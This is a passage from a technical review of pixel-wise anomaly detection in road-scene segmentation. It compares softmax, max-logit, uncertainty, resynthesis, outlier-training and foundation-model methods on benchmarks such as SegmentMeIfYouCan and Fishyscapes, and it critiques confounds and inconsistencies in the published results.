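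ODIN adds two steps to the softmax score. It divides the logits by a constant t, called the temperature, which flattens the probabilities so that fewer are near 100%. It also shifts every input pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the network's confidence, then scores the altered image. The shift should help because it tends to raise confidence more on familiar than on unfamiliar content.

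The table shows how temperature affects three invented pixels. The striped animal from the introduction has a logit of 6 for "person" and 0 for every other class.

| Pixel | Largest logits | Softmax score | Entropy | Softmax score at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pedestrian | Person 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Striped animal | Person 6 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Border between a car and a truck | Car 12, truck 12 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

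Plain softmax and entropy both rank the harmless border as the most anomalous pixel, while the high temperature puts the animal first.

The Mahalanobis distance ignores the probabilities and looks at the features h in the layer before the last. For each class, it estimates the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those features on the training images, then measures how far a new pixel lies from the nearest class:

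s = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The covariance scales the distance by the spread of a class's features, so the same deviation counts for less in a class with a wide spread. An unknown object's features should lie far from every class, even if the last layer assigns the object to one.

### Scores from disagreement

Monte Carlo dropout, the technique behind Bayesian DeepLab, and ensembles both produce several predictions for each pixel. Dropout does this by running one network repeatedly, and an ensemble does it by running networks with the same architecture that were trained from different random initial weights. The predictions should agree on known objects, because training constrained them there, and diverge on unknown objects, where it did not.

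The usual measure of divergence is mutual information. With M predictions q₁ to q_M for a pixel and q̄ for their average,

s = H(q̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(qₘ)

The formulas printed by Chan and colleagues and by Blum and colleagues both add the average entropy instead of subtracting it, presumably by mistake. The subtraction matters because it removes the uncertainty that all the predictors share, as an example with three invented pixels shows.

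| Predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 99% road, 1% car | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| All give 50% road, 50% car | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half give 99% road, half give 99% car | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The top row is the dangerous one. If the pixel belongs to a crate and every predictor calls it road, mutual information is zero.

### Results on real photographs

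On the hidden Fishyscapes Lost & Found test, softmax had an AP of 1.8, entropy 2.9 and Bayesian DeepLab 9.8. Entropy and softmax had the same FPR95. Chan and colleagues then compared five of the scores on four sets of real photographs.

| Method | AP, RoadAnomaly21 | FPR95, RoadAnomaly21 | AP, RoadObstacle21 | FPR95, RoadObstacle21 | AP, Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | AP, Lost and Found NoKnown |
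|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scoring | 14.4 | 95% | 0.3 | 95% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Softmax (largest probability) | 28.0 | 72.0% | 15.7 | 16.6% | 5.6 | 30.1 |
| ODIN | 33.1 | 71.7% | 21.2 | 15.4% | 15.5 | 51.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 | 87.0% | 20.9 | 13.1% | 32.9 | 55.0 |
| Dropout | 28.9 | 69.5% | 3.7 | 50.6% | 14.4 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble | 17.7 | 91.1% | 1.1 | 77.2% | 0.3 | 2.9 |

The ensemble's 17.7 on RoadAnomaly21 is only about three points better than guessing, and on Fishyscapes Lost & Found it is no better than guessing. Its score map is mostly speckle. Without the benchmark's size filter, its masks on the 100 RoadAnomaly21 images contain 1,528,861 false regions at an overlap threshold of 0.5, or about 15,000 per image, compared with 713 in total for softmax.

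Dropout matches softmax on RoadAnomaly21 and beats it on both versions of Lost and Found, but on RoadObstacle21 its AP is less than a quarter of softmax's. The Mahalanobis distance is the best of the five on the German roads of Lost and Found, with an FPR95 of 8.7% on the Fishyscapes version compared with 40.5% for softmax, but it does worse than softmax on web photographs from around the world. Chan and colleagues attribute the worse result to its reliance on Cityscapes statistics, a weakness it shares with embedding density.

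ODIN beats softmax on all four sets, but it took 16.7 seconds per image on the test computer, compared with 1.2 for softmax. Dropout took 19.7 seconds and the Mahalanobis distance took 63.6. Blum and colleagues had dropped ODIN from Fishyscapes after early experiments because the temperature helped little and the input shift needed more graphics memory than they had. Hendrycks and colleagues left it out of their street tests because its users tune t and ε for each kind of anomaly, which a car can't do for an object nobody has seen yet.

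### Where the uncertainty goes

Softmax probabilities indicate reasonably well which of the 19 classes a pixel belongs to. In a side experiment, Blum and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores could pick out misclassified pixels in foggy and foreign street scenes. Softmax reached an AP of 67.4, against 38.9 for random scoring, and Bayesian DeepLab's mutual information reached 70.4. The small lead may not mean much, since Bayesian DeepLab segmented these scenes worse (mIoU 30.3 against 45.5), which left more errors for its score to find. Softmax evidently carries information about classification errors, but much less about whether a pixel belongs to any of the 19 classes.

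A lot of the uncertainty falls on the borders between known objects. In the sample images of Hendrycks and colleagues, softmax marks the outlines of cars and buildings as anomalous. A person can ignore these outlines, but they fill the top of the ranking, where AP is most sensitive. The effect is worst for small obstacles, because a street scene has far more border pixels than pixels on a distant crate.

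Unfamiliar road surfaces also raise uncertainty. Wet asphalt and gravel look different from the roads in Cityscapes, so predictors that agree on a German city street may disagree on them, which raises mutual information and causes the road itself to be flagged as an anomaly. This would explain why dropout performed passably on Lost and Found but badly on RoadObstacle21.

The networks in an ensemble may not disagree about the obstacle itself. They have the same architecture and training images, and in those images almost everything surrounded by asphalt is asphalt. They all learn this pattern despite their different starting weights. If they all label a box "road" with high confidence, averaging their predictions gives the same wrong label.

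That account fits the ensemble's low scores, but it doesn't fully explain a result as poor as chance, because networks that agree on most crates should still disagree on a few. Weak networks or a flaw in the set-up are other possible causes, and readers can't rule them out because the paper omits the ensemble from its list of networks and their accuracy.

### Different networks in the same table

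A more general problem with comparing softmax and dropout is that the two scores come from different networks. Chan and colleagues computed softmax, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance on a DeepLabv3+ network with a WideResNet38 backbone (the part that extracts the features), which has an mIoU of 90.3 on the Cityscapes validation images. For dropout, they used a DeepLabv3+ with an Xception backbone and an mIoU of 80.3. The real gap in mIoU may be wider, because Blum and colleagues also report 80.3 for the unmodified Xception network, but only 73.8 for their version with dropout layers.

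This makes the results on RoadObstacle21 look suspicious. Four methods scored below plain softmax: dropout, the void classifier, embedding density and the ensemble. The first three are the only methods that ran on the Xception network, and the ensemble's network is unknown. All three ideas may be bad at finding obstacles on unfamiliar roads, but it is at least as plausible that the Xception network performs worse on those roads whatever score is computed from it. The table is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

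In Fishyscapes, Bayesian DeepLab beat softmax even though its network was less accurate, which makes its lead stronger evidence for the uncertainty score itself. It still flagged more than a third of normal pixels as anomalous at 95% recall.

Hendrycks and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, since they trained the same architecture, a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone, for both softmax and dropout. Their dropout score is the variance of the probabilities across runs, not mutual information.

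| Score | AP, StreetHazards | FPR95, StreetHazards | AP, BDD-Anomaly | FPR95, BDD-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (largest probability) | 6.6 | 33.7% | 3.7 | 24.5% |
| Dropout | 7.5 | 79.4% | 4.3 | 16.6% |
| Maximum logit | 10.6 | 26.5% | 5.4 | 14.0% |

With the same architecture, dropout has a slightly higher AP on both sets. But on the simulated streets of StreetHazards it more than doubles the false positive rate, so part of its poor performance at high recall does seem to come from the score. AP does not collapse here as it does on RoadObstacle21, but these networks were tested on street scenes much like those they were trained on.

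### Keeping the size of the logits

The best row in that table needs less computation than any other. The maximum logit score skips softmax altogether:

s = −max_c z_c

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it can't distinguish a pixel where every class fits badly from one where every class fits well if those differences are the same. The maximum logit can distinguish them, and on the three invented pixels it is 15 for the pedestrian, 12 for the border and 6 for the striped animal, so the animal ranks as the most anomalous.

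Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit score for networks with hundreds of classes, where softmax splits its probability between near-identical classes and ordinary objects can get low confidence. They suggest that in street scenes the improvement over softmax confidence comes from the borders between objects. There, the logit of one class falls as the other's rises, and the larger of the two stays about the same. This makes the false outlines around objects in the anomaly map fainter, but doesn't remove them.

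The maximum logit has a flaw of its own, which Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, set out to fix. Its normal range differs between classes. A network typically produces larger logits for road, which fills the training images, than for train, which is rare. An obstacle that the network mislabels as road can therefore have a larger logit than a perfectly normal train. The fix is to measure each pixel against the usual range of its predicted class ĉ:

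S = (max_c z_c − μ_ĉ) / σ_ĉ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the maximum logit over all training pixels that the network assigns to that class, and the anomaly score is −S. Suppose μ and σ are 20 and 3 for road, and 8 and 2 for train. A crate that the network labels road with a maximum logit of 13 scores 2.3, while a real train with a maximum logit of 8.5 scores −0.25. Under the plain maximum logit, the train would look more anomalous than the crate.

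The method then replaces scores near class borders with those of neighbouring pixels farther from the border, and smooths the map. It needs no retraining or examples of anomalies, and it raises processing time from 60.5 to 75.0 milliseconds per image. Jung and colleagues tested it on four backbones, with the following AP on Fishyscapes Lost & Found.

| Backbone | mIoU | Softmax | Maximum logit | Standardised, with clean-up |
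|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 80.3 | 6.0 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.8 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 18.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 75.7 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 17.0 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 72.7 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 14.4 |

The table also roughly indicates the size of the confound. Changing the backbone changes the softmax score's AP by a factor of at most 2.3, while changing the score on a fixed backbone changes AP by a factor of 3.5 to 6.5. On this test the score matters more than the network, but the network still has a considerable effect. Ranking the backbones by mIoU gives the same order as ranking them by AP only for the standardised score.

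On the hidden test set, the standardised score reached 31.1, compared with 1.8 for softmax and 9.8 for Bayesian DeepLab. So the networks held usable information about unknown objects, and softmax discarded much of it. Cleaning up the borders afterwards can't recover it. When Jung and colleagues applied the clean-up steps to the plain softmax score, AP rose by only 1.1 points and FPR95 got 3.2 points worse.

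They also measured how much each score would reduce segmentation accuracy on ordinary street images. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels in Fishyscapes Lost & Found, then ran the network on normal Cityscapes images and treated flagged pixels as unknown. The mIoU fell from 80.3 to 19.2 with softmax and to 26.2 with the maximum logit, but only to 68.7 with the standardised score.

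The gains are smaller on web photographs. On the original RoadAnomaly set, where anomalies cover about a tenth of the pixels, AP was 20.6 for softmax, 24.4 for the maximum logit and 25.8 for the full method. FPR95 still improved from 68.4% for softmax to 49.7% for the full method. The class means come from Cityscapes, so they probably fit foreign roads less well. Jung and colleagues also warn that smoothing might erase obstacles as small as noise.

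Ordinary background pixels can also have low logits. In newer experiments by Xia and colleagues, many such pixels look anomalous by their energy but normal by their entropy. Energy is closely related to the maximum logit, but it combines all the logits instead of taking the largest. A blurry stretch of distant fence may produce small logits for every class and still clearly be a fence. If its logits are 6 for "fence" and 0 for the rest, a formula that uses only a single pixel's logits cannot distinguish it from the striped animal without at least using which class scored highest.

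### The same baselines on transformers

Most recent methods build on mask transformers such as Mask2Former, which predict a set of masks, each with its own class probabilities, instead of classifying each pixel separately. A pixel's value for class c is the sum over all masks of the mask's strength at that pixel times the mask's probability for c. The softmax baseline becomes one minus the pixel's largest class value.

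This score has the same name as the ordinary softmax score but behaves differently. Ordinary softmax probabilities for the known classes must sum to 100%, whereas here a pixel that no mask covers strongly gets a low value for every class. If a road mask covers a crate with a strength of only 0.1, the anomaly score is about 0.9. If it covers the crate at 0.95 and is 99% sure of being road, the score is 0.06 and the crate is missed, as can happen with ordinary softmax.

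*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) applies softmax, entropy and the maximum logit to Mask2Former and describes the maximum logit as much better than softmax. But its printed formulas for the two differ only by the constant 1, so they would rank every pixel identically if both used the same normalised values. Any difference must come from leaving the class or mask scores unnormalised. *Prior2Former* (2025) also applies class-wise standardisation to Mask2Former and adds a baseline that ignores the classes and uses only the strongest mask at each pixel.

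Published comparisons sometimes mix results from older and newer networks. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists softmax on RoadAnomaly with an AP of 20.59 and an FPR95 of 68.44%, and the maximum logit with 24.44 and 64.85%. These figures are identical to those Jung and colleagues reported in 2021 for a convolutional network. The same table lists an AP of 78.45 for RbA, a method built on Mask2Former, without outlier training. Some of that gap may come from RbA's anomaly score and some from the newer network, but the table can't show how much.

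It also reports softmax results on the public images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, with an AP of 40.4 on the anomaly track and 43.4 on the obstacle track. Both are well above the 28.0 and 15.7 reported in 2021, but the 2021 scores were for the hidden test images, on which the same method can score very differently.

The baselines persist partly because they are easy to apply to new settings. *DriveOSS*, for example, uses both softmax and the maximum logit for anomalies in three dimensions. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) instead uses softmax to choose where to search. It freezes a mask transformer, computes its softmax score, and trains a small extra branch that looks for anomalies only where the score exceeds 0.1. The method reached an AP of 96.6 on RoadAnomaly21 and 90.6 on RoadObstacle21.

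A threshold of 0.1 is low enough to include many harmless borders, which the trained branch can then reject, but the branch can't easily recover an obstacle that the threshold excludes. For example, a crate that the frozen network classifies as road with a score of 0.06 falls outside the region the branch covers, unless its edges score higher. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which has tiny obstacles, the method's AP was 77.8, compared with 93.6 for PixOOD. Mu and colleagues attribute this to their method's reliance on the layout of the scene. Obstacles missed by the softmax score could also contribute.

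## Methods built for the task and their cost to ordinary segmentation

Methods designed for road anomalies mostly follow one of two strategies. Reconstruction methods redraw the street as it would look without anomalies and search for differences from the photograph. Outlier training teaches a network to flag unknown objects by showing it examples. Both scored far above plain softmax in SegmentMeIfYouCan, but retraining a network to flag anomalies can make it worse at labelling roads, cars and people.

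### Redrawing the street

Image resynthesis, which Lis and colleagues proposed together with the RoadAnomaly photographs, has three steps:

1. An ordinary segmentation network gives every pixel one of the known classes.
2. A generator trained on Cityscapes paints a realistic street from this class map alone.
3. A discrepancy network compares the painted street with the photograph and marks the differences that matter.

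If the segmentation network labels a crate as road, the generator draws road there, so the crate is missing from the generated image. Some earlier methods instead used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Lis and colleagues found that autoencoders tend to return a slightly worse copy of the whole image, including the crate.

Subtracting the generated picture from the photograph doesn't work, because the class map contains no colours and a red car may be generated as a blue one. The discrepancy network therefore has to learn which differences to ignore. To train it, Lis and colleagues change the labels of randomly chosen Cityscapes objects, for example from "car" to "person", and generate the street from the altered map. The network learns to mark the altered objects, so it needs no examples of unknown ones. A version that received only the photograph and the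 class map did worse than the full network but was still competitive, so the generated picture doesn't account for all of the method's success.

Di Biase and colleagues point out that resynthesis does badly when the segmentation network breaks an unknown object into a jumble of classes, such as a dog labelled partly person, partly vegetation and partly terrain. The generator can't produce a sensible image from those labels, but the network's uncertainty is high there. Resynthesis copes better when the network gives the object a single wrong class or blends it into the background, cases where the network is often confident and uncertainty scores fail.

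Their method, SynBoost, therefore uses both signals. It computes the softmax entropy, the gap between the two largest softmax values, and a "perceptual difference" between the features that an image-classification network extracts from the photograph and from the painted picture. The comparison network receives these three maps as extra input. SynBoost then takes a weighted average of the network's output and the three maps.

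SynBoost also trains on Cityscapes void regions as examples of anomalies. The next table shows what each part adds on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, with the mean and standard deviation over five training runs.

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SynBoost | 55 ± 5 | 40% ± 5 |
| Without the final averaging | 58 ± 9 | 66% ± 8 |
| Also without the uncertainty maps | 39 ± 9 | 64% ± 10 |
| Also without void regions in training | 15 ± 5 | 63% ± 12 |
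| Di Biase and colleagues' version of image resynthesis | 6 ± 1 | 48% ± 12 |

Training on void regions raises AP from 15 to 39, so SynBoost owes much of its lead to real examples of unclassified objects and is partly an outlier-trained method. The final averaging makes no clear difference to AP but cuts the false positive rate from 66% to 40%. Changing only the random starting weights moves AP by several points, more than the margin between many published methods.

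Road inpainting erases the road square by square and redraws each square without a class map. Lis and colleagues give the image-filling software a region of 400 by 400 pixels around each square. If they erased the whole road at once, the software would have no sample of the road surface, and the result would differ from the photograph everywhere. If a square covers only part of an obstacle, the software can paint the missing part back in, leaving little difference from the photograph, so the squares overlap.

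### Training on unknown objects

The simplest outlier training uses the void regions of the street images, which the void classifier learns as an extra class. Blum and colleagues also tried training the network to be uncertain on void pixels, but the extra class detected anomalies better on all of their test sets.

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, kept the idea of training for uncertainty but replaced the void pixels with photographs from COCO. Their loss has one term for street images and one for outlier images:

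L = (1 − λ) × E_street[−ln p_y] + λ × E_outlier[−(1/q) Σ_c ln p_c]

Here p_c is the softmax probability of class c, y is the correct class, q is the number of classes (19), E is an average over the training pixels, and λ sets the weight of the outlier term. The street term is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the correct class has a high probability. The outlier term is smallest when all 19 classes are equally probable, which is also when entropy is highest.

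The invented striped animal, with a probability of 96% for "person", has an outlier loss of 5.73 and an entropy of 0.30. If training made all 19 class probabilities equal, the loss would fall and the entropy would rise to the same value, ln 19, or 2.94. The anomaly score is the entropy, so the method adds nothing to the network and takes no extra time while driving.

The outlier set contained 46,751 COCO photographs, after excluding images with Cityscapes classes or too few pixels. Each training pass combined the 2,975 Cityscapes training images with 297 of these photographs, chosen at random, with λ set to 0.9. Training stopped after four passes, so it used at most 1,188 outlier photographs. On Lost and Found, AP rose from 46 to 76 and FPR95 fell from 35% to 9%.

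The choice of outlier images seems to matter more than the loss. On the hidden FS Static test, Blum and colleagues trained for uncertainty on void pixels and reached an AP of 27.5, while Chan and colleagues did the same with COCO images and reached 87. The two teams used different networks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Chan and colleagues consider the void regions too uniform and specific to Cityscapes.

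They also add a filter to remove false alarms, a logistic regression that uses the size, shape and entropy of each flagged region to estimate whether it touches a real obstacle. The table compares the filter and the retraining on Lost and Found, where a flagged region counts as correct if it overlaps an obstacle by even a single pixel. The unfiltered rows use the entropy threshold with the fewest errors, and the filtered rows use the lower threshold that the paper recommends.

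| Network | Missed obstacles | False regions | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,084 | 158 | 1,242 |
| With outlier training | 613 | 327 | 940 |
| Original, with filter | 302 | 412 | 714 |
| With outlier training and filter | 308 | 290 | 598 |

The filter removes more errors than the outlier training does, but its advantage may be inflated because it was trained on labels from the Lost and Found test set. It was never tested on a region used to train it, but its training data could have included the same object in a neighbouring frame.

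### Scores on real photographs

Chan and colleagues compared these methods for SegmentMeIfYouCan and also ran them on two versions of Lost and Found. Fishyscapes Lost & Found scores methods on the whole image, and the NoKnown version scores them only on the road.

| Method | Outlier images | AP, RoadAnomaly21 | FPR95, RoadAnomaly21 | AP, RoadObstacle21 | FPR95, RoadObstacle21 | AP, Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | AP, NoKnown |
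|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | None | 28.0 | 72.0% | 15.7 | 16.6% | 5.6 | 30.1 |
| Void classifier | Cityscapes void | 36.8 | 63.5% | 9.2 | 41.5% | 11.7 | 4.4 |
| Image resynthesis | None | 52.3 | 25.9% | 37.2 | 4.7% | 5.1 | 57.1 |
| Road inpainting | None | Not run | Not run | 52.6 | 47.1% | Not run | 83.0 |
| SynBoost | Cityscapes void | 56.4 | 61.9% | 70.3 | 3.1% | 64.9 | 81.8 |
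| Maximised entropy | COCO | 85.5 | 15.0% | 85.1 | 0.8% | 44.3 | 77.9 |

Maximised entropy is far ahead of the other methods on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, which the benchmark paper cites as evidence of how important outlier images are. SynBoost has a slightly higher AP than image resynthesis on RoadAnomaly21, but its FPR95 is more than twice as high, so it ranks some anomalous pixels very low.

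Image resynthesis scores 57.1 when only the road is evaluated, but 5.1, slightly below softmax, when the rest of the street is included. Anomalies are rarer over the whole street, but this explains only part of the drop, since random scoring falls only from 0.8 to 0.3. Most of the loss probably comes from buildings and parked cars that the generator reproduces badly.

### The cost in mIoU

Fishyscapes reports each method's mIoU on ordinary Cityscapes images next to its anomaly scores. The next table combines results from Blum et al. and Di Biase et al. The outlier head is a second output that learns to separate street pixels from pixels in unrelated images.

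| Method | mIoU | AP, Fishyscapes Lost & Found | AP, FS Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network, softmax entropy | 80.3 | 2.9 | 15.4 |
| Trained to be uncertain on void | 79.0 | 1.7 | 27.5 |
| Outlier head | 77.3 | 30.9 | 84.0 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 73.8 | 9.8 | 48.7 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 70.5 | 34.3 | 31.3 |
| Void classifier | 70.4 | 10.3 | 45.0 |
| SynBoost | 83.5 | 43.2 | 72.6 |

The void classifier loses 9.9 points of mIoU, equivalent to two well-segmented classes out of 19 dropping to zero. Blum and colleagues saw a trade-off between anomaly detection and ordinary segmentation in these results. They attributed it to the special training losses, some of which were unstable or did not converge.

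SynBoost avoids the loss because it leaves the segmentation network alone, and its mIoU is higher only because it started from a better network. Di Biase and colleagues conclude that good anomaly detection doesn't have to reduce segmentation quality. Their results support that, but SynBoost needs more computing time because the car has to run the generator and the comparing network for every image. They also built a lighter version from faster networks, which had an AP of 36.0, compared with 55.1 for the full version, and an mIoU of 70.6.

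Maximised entropy lowered mIoU by about one point, from 90 to 89, on the DeepLabv3+ network that Chan and colleagues used for their main results. The loss was larger on a weaker network, DualGCN, where mIoU fell from 80 to 76 and AP on Lost and Found rose only from 36 to 51.

The figure of 90 also looks high, because Di Biase and colleagues report 83.5 for what appears to be the same network. Its developers may have included the Cityscapes validation images in its training, which could explain the difference. If so, the one-point loss was measured on images the network had been trained on, and the loss on new streets could be different.

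### Attempts to avoid the cost

Residual pattern learning (RPL) freezes the segmentation network and trains a small branch beside it on outlier images. The branch corrects the network's internal features. RPL uses the corrected features only to compute the anomaly score and still predicts class labels from the original ones, so the mIoU cannot change. LARAD separates anomaly scoring from class prediction in a similar way.

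DenseHybrid estimates both how likely a pixel is to come from outlier images rather than street images and how rare its features are among known classes, and combines the two estimates into one score. An object that resembles none of the outlier images can still get a high score if its features are rare, which should make the method less dependent on the choice of outliers.

Other methods build on mask transformers. RbA ("rejected by all") flags pixels that score low for every known class. Mask2Anomaly also scores masks, and adds training to separate known regions from anomalous ones, using outliers made from COCO objects. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes RbA as detecting anomalies without harming performance on the known classes.

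The scores below come from their paper and from the leaderboard that Sodano and colleagues recorded in January 2024.

| Method | Outlier training | AP, RoadAnomaly21 | FPR95, RoadAnomaly21 | AP, RoadObstacle21 | FPR95, RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 78.0 | 9.8% | 87.1 | 0.2% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 88.7 | 14.6% | 93.3 | 0.2% |
| RbA | Yes | 94.5 | 4.6% | Not listed | Not listed |
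| RbA | No | 86.1 | 15.9% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Maskomaly (also mask-based) | No | 93.4 | 6.9% | Not listed | Not listed |

DenseHybrid has a lower AP than maximised entropy on RoadAnomaly21 but also a lower false positive rate. It does worse on the older RoadAnomaly set, where He and colleagues list an AP of 31.4 and an FPR95 of 64.0%. The share of anomalous pixels can't explain the difference in FPR95 between the two sets, so the two results may come from differently trained versions.

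RbA without outlier training does about as well as maximised entropy did with it, although some of that improvement may come from RbA's newer type of network. Outlier training raises RbA's AP by 8.4 points, but Maskomaly scores almost as high without it.

Sodano and colleagues show that training on void regions doesn't have to reduce mIoU much either. Their network has one decoder for the ordinary classes and another for anomalies, which pushes the features of known pixels away from zero and those of void pixels towards it. Its mIoU on Cityscapes was 70.8, against 71.1 for the ordinary version, and on BDD-Anomaly it lost 1.3 points. The separate decoder may explain why mIoU fell so much less than with the void classifier. However, the ordinary version is a light network whose mIoU is only about as high as the void classifier's was after its drop.

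### Counting false flags with open-set IoU

The usual mIoU evaluates only the class labels, not the anomaly mask. A method that freezes its segmentation network therefore shows no drop in mIoU, even if its mask covers half of a harmless road. But a car that acts on the mask can't use the label "road" on those pixels, so it loses correct labels whenever the method raises a false alarm.

Open-set IoU measures the labels and the mask together. For each known class c it uses the ordinary formula with wider definitions of the errors:

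open-set IoU(c) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

- TP is the number of pixels of class c that have the correct label and no anomaly flag.
- FN is the number of pixels of class c that have a wrong label or an anomaly flag.
- FP is the number of unflagged pixels labelled c that belong to another class or to an anomaly.

The final score is the average over the known classes. Anomalies don't count as a class of their own, but a missed anomaly lowers the score of the class it was mistaken for.

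Suppose an image contains 9,000 pixels of road, 100 of a pole and 100 of a crate. The network labels the road and the pole perfectly, so its ordinary mIoU on these two classes is 100%. A threshold that flags 95 of the crate's pixels also flags 450 road pixels and 40 pole pixels. The network labels the other 5 crate pixels as road.

| Class | TP | FP | FN | Open-set IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 8,550 | 5 | 450 | 94.9% |
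| Pole | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60.0% |

The average is 77.5%, although the mask flags only about 5% of the normal pixels. Thin objects such as poles are affected most, because uncertainty is often highest along borders, and borders make up nearly all of a thin object.

Jung and colleagues measured part of this effect in their experiment with flagged Cityscapes images. Those images contain no anomalies, so the result includes correct labels lost to false flags but not anomalies mistaken for known classes.

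Chan and colleagues ran a similar test with their entropy score, scaled from 0 to 1. At thresholds of 0.3 and above, flagging changed mIoU by less than one point. At 0.2, flagging lowered mIoU by 5 points for the original network and 3 for the retrained one, so outlier training made low thresholds less harmful.

A network can raise many false alarms with only a small loss in IoU. At a threshold of 0.3, the retrained network flagged only 0.3% of the road pixels in Lost and Found, but they formed 8,068 false regions, nearly seven per image. These regions are so small that they would barely lower open-set IoU. Open-set IoU measures the effect on ordinary segmentation better than ordinary mIoU does, but it doesn't replace a count of false regions.

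### Generality or resemblance

Outlier training might teach a network to recognise anything unfamiliar, or only things that look like the outlier images. Chan and colleagues stress that their training and test images come from separate datasets, but acknowledge that some test objects resemble the training material, such as test dogs that share features with COCO cats. Other test objects, such as pylons and styrofoam, have no such counterpart.

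The overlap is greatest on FS Static, where every kind of pasted object has a COCO class, so the AP of 87 is weak evidence that the method can find new kinds of object. RoadAnomaly21 is a harder test, although COCO also covers some of its animals.

RoadObstacle21 gives better evidence of generality. Its obstacles include sleighs and tree stumps, which are not COCO classes, and maximised entropy still reaches an AP of 85.1 on it. Detecting the stuffed toys is less surprising, since COCO has a teddy bear class.

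The results on Lost and Found suggest that the kind of outlier image also matters. SynBoost, trained on void regions from Cityscapes, scores 64.9 on the Fishyscapes version, compared with 44.3 for maximised entropy, which was trained on COCO objects. Cityscapes void objects were filmed with the same type of camera as the Lost and Found obstacles and at similar distances, while objects in COCO photographs are often large and close. However, the two methods differ in much more than their outliers, and maximised entropy scores higher on RoadObstacle21, which also shows small objects on European roads.

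Training on outlier images also doesn't guarantee a good result. He et al. list an AP of 5.0 on RoadObstacle21 for PEBAL, another outlier-trained method, compared with 15.7 for plain softmax. They write that such methods depend on how diverse and relevant the outliers are.

A more direct test would be to remove all animals from the COCO outliers, retrain the network, and score it on the animal images of RoadAnomaly21. With the full COCO set, maximised entropy reaches an AP of 92.2 on those images. If AP stayed close to that after retraining, the network would have learned something general about unfamiliar objects. If it fell towards softmax's score, most of the gain on animals would come from their resemblance to the animals in COCO.

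## Foundation models and open-vocabulary methods on the benchmarks

Foundation models are large networks pretrained on very broad image collections and reused for many tasks, so they have learned from far more than the sample of unrelated objects used in outlier training. Shoeb and colleagues put segmentation methods that use these models in a separate category. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 supply image features, which a method can compare with those of the known classes. SAM, the Segment Anything Model, outlines whatever a box or point indicates. CLIP matches pictures with text, so a method can check whether a region looks like "a car" or "a traffic light".

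### Comparing features with the known classes

DINOv2 learned from images without labels. It cuts a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into an embedding. PixOOD, the method that de Martino and colleagues adapted for vehicles, keeps DINOv2 fixed and works out how well each of the 19 classes explains a patch:

1. A small network gives the patch a logit for the class.
2. A search finds the nearest of 1,000 prototypes, which are typical embeddings of that class, and records the distance.
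3. A formula compares how common this logit and distance are among the class's training patches with how common they should be among unknown objects. The result is a ratio r.
4. A lookup table turns r into a rank F, the share of the class's training patches whose ratio is no higher.

The anomaly score is

s = 1 − max_c F_c(r_c)

If a patch of a crate has a rank of 0.02 for "road" and a lower rank for every other class, its anomaly score is 0.98. PixOOD needs no outlier images, and because F is a rank, a threshold can be interpreted before anyone has seen an anomaly. At a threshold of 0.99, the method flags at most 1% of the training patches, although it may flag many more on an unfamiliar street.

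PixOOD's published scores are inconsistent. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) lists an AP of 96.4 and an FPR95 of 4.3% on RoadAnomaly, but an AP of 68.9 and an FPR95 of 54.3% on RoadAnomaly21. Both sets are web photographs, and RoadAnomaly21 has the larger share of anomalous pixels, which should raise AP. JSRNet, an earlier method with the same first author as PixOOD, shows the same pattern, with APs of 94.4 and 33.6. Both methods' RoadAnomaly scores probably count only the road. If so, they aren't comparable with whole-image scores, and PixOOD's AP of 93.6 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found may have the same problem.

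In de Martino and colleagues' experiment with Lost and Found, the AP of their version of PixOOD fell from 87.5 on the road to 0.2 on the whole image, and its FPR95 rose from 1.8% to 70.5%. Some of the extra false alarms may be real unknown objects beside the road, like bins, but these can't cover most of a street scene.

Hölle and colleagues also use fixed DINOv2 features, but train a small classifier to separate street patches from COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes. With equal numbers of both, the classifier's odds equal the likelihood ratio:

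p(features | unknown) / p(features | known) = P(unknown | features) / P(known | features)

An ordinary classifier can be confidently wrong about features unlike anything in its training data. Hölle and colleagues therefore let the network output an amount of evidence for "unknown" and another for "known", and add 1 to both before taking the ratio. Evidence of 0.2 for "unknown" and 0.1 for "known" then gives 1.2/1.1, or 1.09, instead of 2. On the filtered version of Lost and Found, this raised AP from 73.7 to 80.9 and cut FPR95 from 6.6% to 1.2%.

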